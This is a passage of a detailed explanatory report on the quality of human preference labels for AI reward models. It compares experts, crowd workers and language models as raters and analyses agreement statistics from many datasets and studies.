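Thompson's criticism is convincing about hiring. Real experts aren't clones, and in a difficult field a random group may include nobody who can improve on a wrong answer. Page himself says the result depends on conditions, including that the problem-solvers are all reasonably capable. The theorem gives no reason to prefer random raters to mathematicians for checking a proof. But Thompson's argument doesn't affect the identity about averages, so the warning about experts who all err in the same direction still applies.

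### What happens when researchers add errors

To test how label errors affect reward models, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained models of two sizes on Anthropic's preference data after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved with about 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Simple algebra predicts halving at roughly 25%.

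Accuracy is slow to show the damage because it counts a pair of answers as correctly ranked however small the gap between their scores. The scores also depended more on answer length as the errors increased. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Even random errors can therefore push a reward model towards a simple rule, such as favouring longer answers, when they obscure the signal in the ratings.

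Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with the model trained on unswapped labels. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model trained on those labels gave its choices higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. The judging model was also trained on Anthropic's imperfect labels, so the experiment measures the effect of adding errors to labels that already contained some.

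Which pairs had errors mattered more than how many errors there were. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of held-out comparisons. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. If this holds generally, developers should spend the most on getting close calls right. It isn't clear that close calls require raters with doctorates, however, since two answers can score similarly because both are bland. The test was also extreme, because it reversed every close call, and real raters would get many of them right.

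Raters make more mistakes when two answers are similar in quality. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) simulated annotators with this tendency and ran more than 12,000 training runs, varying the error rate from 5% to 38% and the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. Reward models got worse with more errors and better with more labels, as the formulas predict. The standard Bradley–Terry method did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, training the model to classify each answer separately as a winner or loser did better, so a developer can offset some of the effect of rater errors by changing the training method.

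Sun and colleagues also show that accuracy depends on the answers as well as the raters. In their mathematical example, raters are right 67.5% of the time. Doubling either the raters' sensitivity to differences in quality or the variation in quality among the answers raises this to 77.8%, so a developer could gain about ten points without replacing any raters. When the researchers compared two middling answers out of ten, training often failed to produce a useful reward model. Comparing the best with the worst worked much better, but they needed a reward model to pick those pairs, and a developer training its first one wouldn't have that.

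Benchmarks can also make random errors look fairly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the average score on one benchmark from 0.843 to 0.804. Systematic shifts in the ratings did no more harm, leaving scores between 0.808 and 0.846. Shared errors are dangerous only when they are tied to some feature of the answers, such as a confident tone, that the reward model can learn to reward.

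### How many errors real data contain

Estimated error rates vary widely between published preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for Anthropic's data and 3.6% for HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2. If these estimates are right, one HelpSteer label would be worth about 18 of Anthropic's. The 39% estimate fits well with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers. But Anthropic asked its raters for their own opinions, so much of the estimated error may be honest disagreement. The difference between the datasets also can't be attributed to the raters' qualifications, because the two projects used different instructions, tasks and filtering too.

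Both that paper and *CleanRM* (2026) also argue that error rates vary from one comparison to the next, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. This violates the 1/(2*p* − 1)² rule's assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. A rater with an average accuracy of 80% might be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and more labels from that rater would not settle the hard ones. *CleanRM* proposes combining a large set of noisy labels with a few clean ones. If this works, a developer could pay experts for a small, carefully checked set and leave the rest to cheaper raters.

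*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set produced almost no improvement. When people and AI models curated the pairs first, performance rose steadily. Random errors alone would not easily explain the lack of improvement from uncurated pairs, because many of them should average out over 12 million labels. Shared errors might explain it, and so might pairs that added no new information. The human part of the work took fewer than 20 trained annotators about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, which is too little to cover attorneys' rates.

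### Matching questions to specialists

If raters are accurate only in their own fields, the gain from hiring specialists depends on which rater gets which question. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) describes a simulation of this with four artificial teachers, each reliable on a different part of a task. The teachers compared pairs of attempts, and an AI system learned from their choices either to balance a pole on a cart or to make a simulated figure walk. In one condition a random teacher judged each pair, and in the other the most reliable teacher for that pair did.

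| Task | Random teacher | Most reliable teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 396 | 756 |
| Walking | 259 | 890 |

The scores are average rewards over five runs. The same four teachers produced more than three times the reward on the walking task when each judged the pairs they understood. The improvement on the balancing task is less certain because scores varied widely between runs. Some pairs fell between the teachers' specialities, so none of them judged those pairs well. Avoiding such pairs while favouring informative ones raised the scores slightly further, to 794 and 939.

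GlobalLogic gave astrophysics questions to a super rater who knew nothing about the subject, which resembles the random condition. But the simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of better matching, because the program knew exactly how reliable each teacher was on every pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people. A rater's degree subject is a rough substitute. Matching by degree would send a drug question to a pharmacist, but not necessarily to one who knows about drugs for children.

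Another approach is to design the reward model to handle disagreement between raters. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a single reward model for simulated robots with one that combines four specialised parts, to avoid averaging conflicting judgements. The combined model had the best average score in all three groups of tasks, although other methods scored higher on some individual tasks. This approach can help when raters disagree because they apply different standards, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the raters has.

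## Experts and non-experts compared on similar tasks

Experts are worth paying more only if they are right more often than cheaper raters doing the same task. Researchers have compared the two groups for almost twenty years and found gaps ranging from almost nothing to very large, depending mainly on whether the task needs knowledge that non-experts lack. The groups usually differed in other ways too, such as pay, instructions or time spent, so these studies are better evidence about subject knowledge than about degrees.

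### Early comparisons

In *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* (2008), Rion Snow and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, with ten workers labeling each item. In one task, workers rated how strongly newspaper headlines expressed emotions such as anger and joy. A single worker was less reliable than an expert, but an average of four workers' combined ratings was enough to match one expert. In another task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their majority answer matched the experts' answer 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another 91% to 96% of the time. In a third task, on the meaning of a word, the majority differed from the answer key on only one item, where the key turned out to be wrong.

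These tasks needed careful reading rather than specialist knowledge, and the experts' advantage came mostly from practice. The workers seem to have made mostly different mistakes from one another, since pooling their answers would otherwise have helped much less.

Crowd workers can do well even on technical texts if the question is simple. For example, someone who can't follow a virology experiment can often still tell that a sentence describes a method. For the CODA-19 dataset (2020), nine Mechanical Turk workers labeled each part of a coronavirus paper's abstract as background, purpose, method or finding. Their majority label matched a biomedical expert's 82.2% of the time, while two experts matched each other 85.0% of the time.

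Translation gave a very different result. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google, re-examined a 2020 competition between translation systems. Crowd workers had scored some of the machine translations above human ones. Freitag's team asked professional translators to mark every error in the same translations, with the whole document in view. For English to German, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system.

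The translators had used a more thorough method, which could have explained the difference, so the team also had translators and crowd workers give simple scores on the same scale. The translators' scores were still much closer to the detailed error counts. This rules out the method as the main cause, but differences in pay or care, or the translators' knowledge of both languages, could still explain the result. Translators had also produced the error counts, so the comparison may have favoured their profession's idea of a good translation.

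GPQA is the test that best separates having a degree from knowing the subject. David Rein and colleagues published this set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the right field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields, also at doctoral level, answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing would have scored 25%. Both groups had reached about the same stage of education, so the large gap came from the subject they had studied, and a recruiter who required a PhD without specifying the field would have accepted both groups.

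The gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA is unusually large by design, because Rein and colleagues rewarded question writers when non-experts answered incorrectly and removed questions that non-experts found easy. Participants also answered questions rather than judging answers, and a rater who compares two worked solutions can sometimes spot the wrong one without being able to solve the problem.

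### Specialists, careful students and crowd workers

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared four kinds of rater on the same two sets of political texts. The raters decided whether each text in the first set dealt with climate change as a security threat, and whether each text in the second dealt with fiscal policy.

Five specialists labeled texts, two on climate security and three on fiscal policy. Each had a doctorate in political science and worked on the subject they labeled. The three researchers, doctoral students in politics and public policy at Harvard, labeled the same texts without discussing them, as did crowd workers and 13 language models. Everyone followed the same written rules, called a codebook, and none of the people received training.

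Each set had 20 texts, ten on which the language models agreed most ("easy" in the table) and ten on which they agreed least ("hard"). The table gives the share of labels that matched.

| Raters compared | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and specialist | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Student and student | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Specialist and student | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Specialist and language model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
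| Specialist and crowd worker | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Crowd worker and crowd worker | 60.4% | 65.6% |

The specialists agreed with the students almost as often as they agreed with one another. The differences of three to five percentage points are too small to mean much, because the two sets together had only 20 easy and 20 hard texts, and a single text can change a figure by about five points. On the hard texts, even the specialists' agreement was little above the 50% expected by chance.

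Nakamura and colleagues' hard texts are mostly ambiguous or not covered by the codebook, unlike GPQA questions, which have answers that specialists know and outsiders don't. An ambiguous speech might mention drought and regional stability in the same paragraph without connecting them, and knowing more about climate security doesn't settle whether it counts. Developers who send all their hard items to experts will therefore waste money on the ambiguous ones.

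On hard texts, specialists matched crowd workers more often than they matched other specialists. This probably doesn't mean that the crowd workers were good at hard texts, because two groups that both favour one label will often match without reading closely. If each group answered "no" at random 80% of the time, they would match 68% of the time. On the easy texts, where a correct answer is more plausible, the crowd workers were far behind the specialists.

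The researchers also compared the students with the original coders from three earlier studies, who had labeled the same texts. The students disagreed with those coders no more than with each other. On two other sets of texts, for which the original instructions survived, the students were about as consistent as the original coders. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for the students and 0.45 for the coders on one set, and 0.55 and 0.56 on the other.

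These results don't isolate the value of a degree, because the "non-experts" were doctoral students at a famous university and already had the kind of credentials a recruiter would look for. They lacked the specialists' finished doctorates and detailed knowledge of the topic, but neither seems to have mattered for this task. They also had more education, more political knowledge and a greater personal stake in doing the work carefully than the crowd workers did, and the study can't show which of these made the difference.

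### Degrees within one crowd

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether crowd workers with more education did better than those with less. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of a degree, because all 165 workers came from one platform, passed the same attention checks and had the same kind of task. Each worker labeled 20 texts from one of 14 political science studies, one of which also had a version with a clearer codebook.

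On average, a worker's labels matched the students' 65% of the time. Workers with at least a bachelor's degree matched them about five percentage points more often than the others, but they may have been given easier tasks by chance. When the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, the difference fell to 3.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Political knowledge showed the same pattern, falling from 6.3 points to 2.0. Having taken related courses made no clear difference either way.

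The researchers conclude that label quality depends more on the text and the rules than on the person. Their data fit that conclusion but are too limited to establish it. The margin of error around the 3.3-point difference runs from roughly −5 to +11, so a degree might have made no difference or helped a good deal. If matching the students meant being right, a gain of about three points would be enough to justify the premium GlobalLogic paid its super raters. The graduates' degrees could also be in any subject, so the result is weak evidence about requiring a degree in the relevant one.

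### How instructions can hide or imitate a gap

Clearer instructions had a much bigger effect. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 among the students and from 0.05 to 0.36 among crowd workers, although different crowd workers used each version. The share of crowd workers' labels that matched the students' also rose from 60% to 66%, but this change could have been due to chance.

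Experts also need clear instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad paid specialists $250 an hour to check models' answers to questions about images, including college-level questions in 30 subjects. In early trials, all three experts agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Some had marked answers down over trivial doubts, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told them to look for major errors and omissions, agreement rose to 75%.

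This makes comparisons between separate projects hard to interpret. Companies that pay $250 an hour have good reason to write careful guidelines, run trials and allow enough time. If they get better ratings than a rushed project paying $16 an hour, people will attribute the whole difference to the raters' expertise. Google's contract raters complained of convoluted instructions and tight deadlines as well as unfamiliar subjects, so they would have been at a disadvantage in such a comparison even with the right degrees.

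Yasunaga and colleagues give a good example of something experts can add. For the subject questions and the mathematics, the researchers started with answers that reached the correct final result. Experts rejected about 40% of these because the reasoning was flawed, while a program that checked only the final result would have passed them all. But the project had no non-expert group, so we don't know how many of these flaws an attentive non-expert would have found.

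### Graduates and crowd workers rating the same answers

The studies so far mostly asked people to classify texts or answer questions, but reward models learn from preferences between answers. MultiPref is the most useful dataset for comparing how raters choose between answers. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of model answers, each rated by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers.

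Both groups saw the same prompts and answers, which removes two of the usual problems. But the design doesn't separate the degree from subject knowledge, since the graduates had degrees in the field they were rating. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Diverging Preferences* that the project recruited this dataset's raters through Prolific, a website for research participants, and used their education to determine their expertise.

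Zhang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs, not counting cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268. But this figure pools graduates and crowd workers, so it doesn't show whether the two groups had different preferences.

An analyst could answer that question from the data. Four raters make six pairs: one of two graduates, one of two crowd workers and four mixed. If graduates judged by a different standard from crowd workers, the mixed pairs would agree less often than the other two kinds. If graduates were simply more careful, two graduates would agree more often than two crowd workers. MultiPref also includes the time each rating took, so the analyst could check whether any difference came from spending more time.

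Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. A single dispute could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement in MultiPref | Share of disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% |
| Layout | 20% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% |
| Safety | 16% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% |
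| How technical the answer was | 10% |

Subject knowledge would help most with factual errors, which played a part in only 14% of disputes. Since 39% of all pairs were in dispute, those cases make up about 5% of the dataset. A chemist is no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether an answer should use bullet points. A chemist might also prefer a more technical answer than most users want, in which case relying on the chemist's ratings would make the model's answers less like the ones users prefer.

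Experts could contribute more than the 5% figure suggests, because an error that all four raters miss produces no dispute to analyse. These shared errors do the most damage to a reward model. The prompts were also ordinary requests, such as whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. A dataset of questions about drug doses would presumably contain more errors that only specialists can see.

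### What HelpSteer3's agreement figures can't settle

*HelpSteer3-Preference* is larger than MultiPref and assigned different kinds of raters to different subjects. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them rated each pair of answers. They had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not use language models.

| Subject | Extra requirement for raters | Pairs | Weighted kappa |
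|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | Degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency | 8,063 | 0.857 |

The paper attributes this high agreement partly to its strict recruitment. But raters in the general pool, who faced the lowest requirements, agreed just as closely as those with science degrees or programming jobs.

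The requirements may still have helped. If the science questions were harder, people without degrees might have agreed on them much less. Testing this would have required giving some of the science questions to the general pool.

The researchers' data cleaning is an even bigger problem. They deleted every pair that any rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three ratings that agreed most. If those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, they deleted the pair.

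A filter like this can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. Suppose five people choose between answers A and B by tossing coins. At least three must choose the same answer, so keeping the three who agree most always gives perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's scale has six steps rather than two, and some pairs had only three raters, so the effect there is smaller but in the same direction.

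The earlier HelpSteer2 data suggest how large the effect can be. Zhang and colleagues obtained all the original ratings, including those the published dataset had left out, and calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389. The HelpSteer3 paper lists 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a filtered set of comparisons from the same series. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from separate scores for each answer, while HelpSteer2-Preference asked raters to compare answers directly. But that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

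As with HelpSteer2, the filter can drop the rating of the only specialist who noticed a dangerous error, and dropping that rating raises the agreement score.

The lower figure for other languages may have causes other than the raters' ability. A company called Translated supplied those raters, while Scale AI supplied all the rest. Translated's raters more often gave judgements near the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the answers closer in quality. Either could explain at least part of the gap, because kappa tends to be lower when scores are bunched together.

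Reward models trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten percentage points above the previous best. Both tests measure how often a reward model picks the better answer. The degree and experience requirements for raters may have contributed, but the dataset was also more than four times as large as HelpSteer2-Preference, had longer conversations, and added code and 13 languages. The general pool of raters supplied 46% of the pairs. Training on one subject at a time would not isolate the effect of the requirements either, because each kind of rater saw different questions.

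### What a matched experiment would need

None of these studies trained one reward model on credentialed raters' choices and another on ordinary raters' choices about the same pairs of answers. Developers need that comparison most, and MultiPref already has suitable data because every pair has two ratings from each group.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref to teach them how strong a preference was. For each pair, they drew one of the four ratings at random, so their training data mixed graduates' and crowd workers' ratings. To compare the two groups, an experimenter could instead train one model on ratings drawn only from graduates and another on ratings drawn only from crowd workers, keeping everything else the same.

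We can use their results to estimate whether such an experiment could detect a realistic difference. Suppose graduates are right 75% of the time and crowd workers 70%. By the squared-signal rule, a graduate's label is worth (0.5/0.4)², or about 1.56 crowd labels, so training on crowd labels would be like training on 64% as many graduate labels. When Kaufmann and colleagues cut their training data to between 60% and 70% of its full size, the standard method's score on the public test RewardBench 2 fell from 52.6% to about 49%.

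So a five-point advantage in accuracy might raise the test score by almost four points. Scores from training runs on the full data had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 30 runs for each kind of rater, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect an effect of nearly four points. The estimate assumes that errors are random. If crowd workers tend to favor confident answers, the gap could be larger on some questions and not show up in the average.

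One of Kaufmann and colleagues' tests scored reward models against the majority view of all four MultiPref raters. That test would be a poor choice here, because each group's own ratings would help set the standard used to judge it. The experimenter would need questions with independently established answers, and would have to report results for specialist and everyday questions separately. A second version of the experiment should give both groups the same budget instead of the same number of pairs, since a developer that hires cheaper raters can buy more labels.

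Kaufmann and colleagues also improved the reward model without changing the raters, by giving it a measure of how strongly the four raters had agreed on each pair. They still used only one rater's choice as the label. The score on RewardBench 2 rose by three points, to 55.6%, and the method matched the standard one's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. It needs several ratings per pair, but the gain is nearly as large as the estimated gain from replacing 70% raters with 75% raters.

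### Whether models already judge better than ordinary raters

Besides crowd workers, developers can now use language models as a cheap alternative to expert raters. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the models matched the students more closely than the crowd workers did on 11 of 14 tasks. Average alpha with the students was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. On the easy texts, the models matched the specialists 89.5% of the time, almost as often as the doctoral students did. The models dated from May 2024 to April 2026, so developers now have stronger ones.

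That comparison may slightly overstate the models' advantage over crowd workers. The researchers used one of the 13 models, GPT-5.5, to help draft the codebooks, which may have made the wording easier for models to follow. The crowd workers may also have scored lower because they were bored rather than because they lacked ability. Still, for a developer choosing between crowd workers and models, the difference in performance matters more than its cause.

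Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, makes the broader claim that automatic metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality human ratings can improve them further. The position paper cites other studies for this claim instead of testing it, but the claim fits the 2021 finding by Freitag's team that the best automatic measures of translation quality already agreed with professional translators better than crowd workers did.

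Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, had models label texts in finance, biomedicine and law using the guidelines that experts had followed. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 68% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 82% on contract clauses to 44% on the function of passages in legal decisions, which had seven categories. Taking the majority of five answers from the model raised the average only to 70%.

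Tseng and colleagues concluded that models could not directly replace experts. No ordinary raters did the tasks, so the results don't show whether models could replace them. People without legal training might have scored below 44% too. Models have also improved greatly since. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored specialists with doctorates on the hardest part of GPQA, where skilled outsiders had done no better than guessing.

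If models can do what crowd workers do, the case for hiring an expert depends on how much the expert adds to a model's judgement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest models. This is consistent with models replacing ordinary raters before experts on questions that have right answers. The same reasoning doesn't apply to questions about what users like or what the public will accept, because there the developer wants to measure ordinary people's reactions. A model that closely matches three doctoral students can't replace those reactions.

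Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Gehrmann asked several models to decide whether the claims in a summary came from the original article. They matched human judgements 70% to 74% of the time. If two such models made their errors independently, they would give the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time. Some of the human judgements were probably wrong, so both models may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the human. Even so, a second model is a weak check on the first, and a human specialist who is no more accurate than either could still catch errors that both miss.

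## How far experts agree with each other

Most comparisons of experts with cheaper raters use the experts' own answers as the standard. That standard is reliable only if another group of experts would have given similar answers. Agreement among experts varies a lot between panels, and one of the lowest results comes from mental health, where developers have good reason to want professionals.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

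In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. The messages ranged from mild to severe and from vague hints to plain statements. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 answers each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each answer.

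The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising. Each then worked alone, scoring every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score, the ICC for a single rater and Krippendorff's alpha.

| Quality | A | B | C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
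| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

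An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common convention, and all eight are well below that. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' scores has an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56.

This may be partly because the answers were similar. An ICC falls when the things being rated are alike, because raters have few real differences to agree about. The average scores for severity of harm ranged from 3.9 to 4.7, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, so most of the answers were probably fairly safe. Across all the ratings, a psychiatrist's score was typically about half a point from the average of the three.

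Jafari and colleagues found the most disagreement on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm. The typical distance from the average was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, very slightly more for hallucinations and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point. Suicide and self-harm stand out more clearly among the most disputed answers, making up seven of the top ten but only a fifth of the whole set.

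In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good answer. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and so considered a safe answer a failure if it was cold enough to make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and how little information a chatbot has about the user's circumstances.

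The three outlooks had the greatest effect on scores for boundaries. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4 for boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

The interviews explain the other scores less well. C gave the highest scores for harm, and in Jafari and colleagues' rubric a high score means a harmless answer, so C apparently thought the answers were the least harmful. The researchers say the opposite. C may have found the answers safe but inadequate, which isn't quite the outlook they describe.

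### What a negative alpha means

Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of −0.203 means the psychiatrists disagreed roughly 20% more than they would have if all their scores had been shuffled at random.

Alpha can be negative even if no two raters put the answers in opposite orders. Suppose A gives every answer a 4 and C gives every answer a 2. If someone shuffled all the scores and paired them at random, about half of the pairs would match. None of the actual pairs match, so there is twice as much disagreement as expected by chance, and alpha is 1 − 2, or −1. The negative alpha for boundaries probably has a similar cause, because C's scores averaged about a point and a half below the others'. The other three negative values are too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

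Averaging such scores produces a judgement that nobody made. If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries because A thinks it makes its limits clear enough, and C gives it 2 because C thinks it doesn't mention them at all, the average is 3, which the rubric uses for an answer with a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", that is still slightly too directive.

Averaging also gives C very little influence on training. C gave almost every answer the same score, so including C lowers nearly all the averages by a similar amount and hardly changes their order. A reward model trained to rank these answers would mostly learn what A and B prefer.

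### Panels that agreed more

Experts agreed more closely about research reports, the long documents that some AI systems write after searching the web. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree. Three of them compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two raters made the same choice 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

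Agreement was higher on law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.50, than on daily life (0.37) or the arts (0.35). If each report in a pair wins half the time, those values mean that two experts chose the same report about 75%, 69% and 67% of the time. The experts who compared reports on law weren't necessarily lawyers, because the project required a master's degree in any subject and an ability to read long reports critically.

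Two of the project's procedures should have raised these agreement figures. The experts had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and they had a fixed order of priorities for breaking ties between qualities. But the researchers also kept only the two best reports on each question, which should have lowered the figures by removing the easy choices.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model can predict these preferences, but the true limit may be much higher. Suppose every pair has a better report and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. Two experts will then agree about 71% of the time, but the majority of three will be right 92% of the time, so a model that always picks the better report would match 92% of the labels. This reasoning doesn't apply if the experts disagree because they have different tastes,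 and we can't tell from the agreement rate whether they do.

Physicians in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' medical answers, seem to agree more often than this, but their agreement is lower than for the research reports once corrected for chance. They judge whether an answer meets a particular criterion, usually with two physicians to each case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the judgements were passes, physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would have disagreed on only about 35% of cases. Their agreement is therefore roughly equivalent to a kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.43 for the research reports.

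Among HealthBench's physicians, unlike the psychiatrists, differences in general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Most of the variation, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Some of it may reflect different medical outlooks that matter only in certain cases, and some may be inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data don't show how much each contributed.

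Physicians also agreed no better when a case seemed to fall within their own speciality. This is weak evidence against matching raters to questions by qualification, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases that physician had received. They say their test could easily have missed a real effect.

Physicians disagree most about mediocre answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found much less disagreement about clearly good or bad ones, although this is partly true by definition, because they measured an answer's quality by how many physicians passed it. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, two groups of physicians applied the same criteria. Some of their weakest agreement was on plausible answers that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

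Experts can disagree even on simple checks. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested their company's search tool for medical literature. Three experts with PhDs had to decide whether a chatbot's answer stated, contradicted or didn't address a given claim. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.53 on whether the answer stated the claim and 0.49 across all three options. Both scores were below the minimums the researchers had set in advance, 0.80 and 0.667, so they didn't use the panel to certify their AI judge. Alpha ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, but the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. In a separate panel, two experts who rated the relevance of the same search results had a weighted kappa of 0.59.

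The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the three experts slightly more than they agreed with one another (average kappa 0.59, compared with 0.48). Dorm and Vesterbacka rightly don't conclude that the model was the better judge, because it may have been more consistent or may have made the errors that the experts most often shared.

### When discussion helps

AI safety researchers barely agreed with each other when they first judged research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each one, and inferred from the scores which of two proposals each researcher preferred. One researcher's preference matched those of the others 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

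The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the new preferences with those of the two people outside each discussion, so agreement couldn't rise just because a pair had persuaded each other. Agreement fell slightly across all preferences, to 49%, but rose from 59% to 68% among those held with strong confidence.

Discussion therefore seems to have done more to help people recognise which of their judgements others would share than to improve their judgements overall. However, the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues used only confident preferences where the scores differed by at least two points, which raised the estimated agreement to 77%. Because that figure covers only clear cases, it is a poor guide to how often these researchers agree on an ordinary pair of proposals.

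### What experts say and what they do

Asking experts to write down their standards may not help a developer deal with disagreement. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and IT scored patent-based business ideas and later described how they scored them. The researchers then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert. Given an expert's professional background, the model predicted the exact score 20% to 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria made it less accurate for seven of the nine.

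This may mean that experts can't fully explain their judgements, as with the intensive-care nurses who sensed infections before they could explain how they knew. But the experts filled in the questionnaires after scoring, so they may have described standards they hadn't used. The model was also far weaker than current ones, which might make better use of the same descriptions.

The experts also changed their own scores. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though none had moved by more than one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many proposals were rescored, and their percentages would fit as few as eight scores. The result is a reason to test experts twice, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much their scores change.

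### Scores and comparisons

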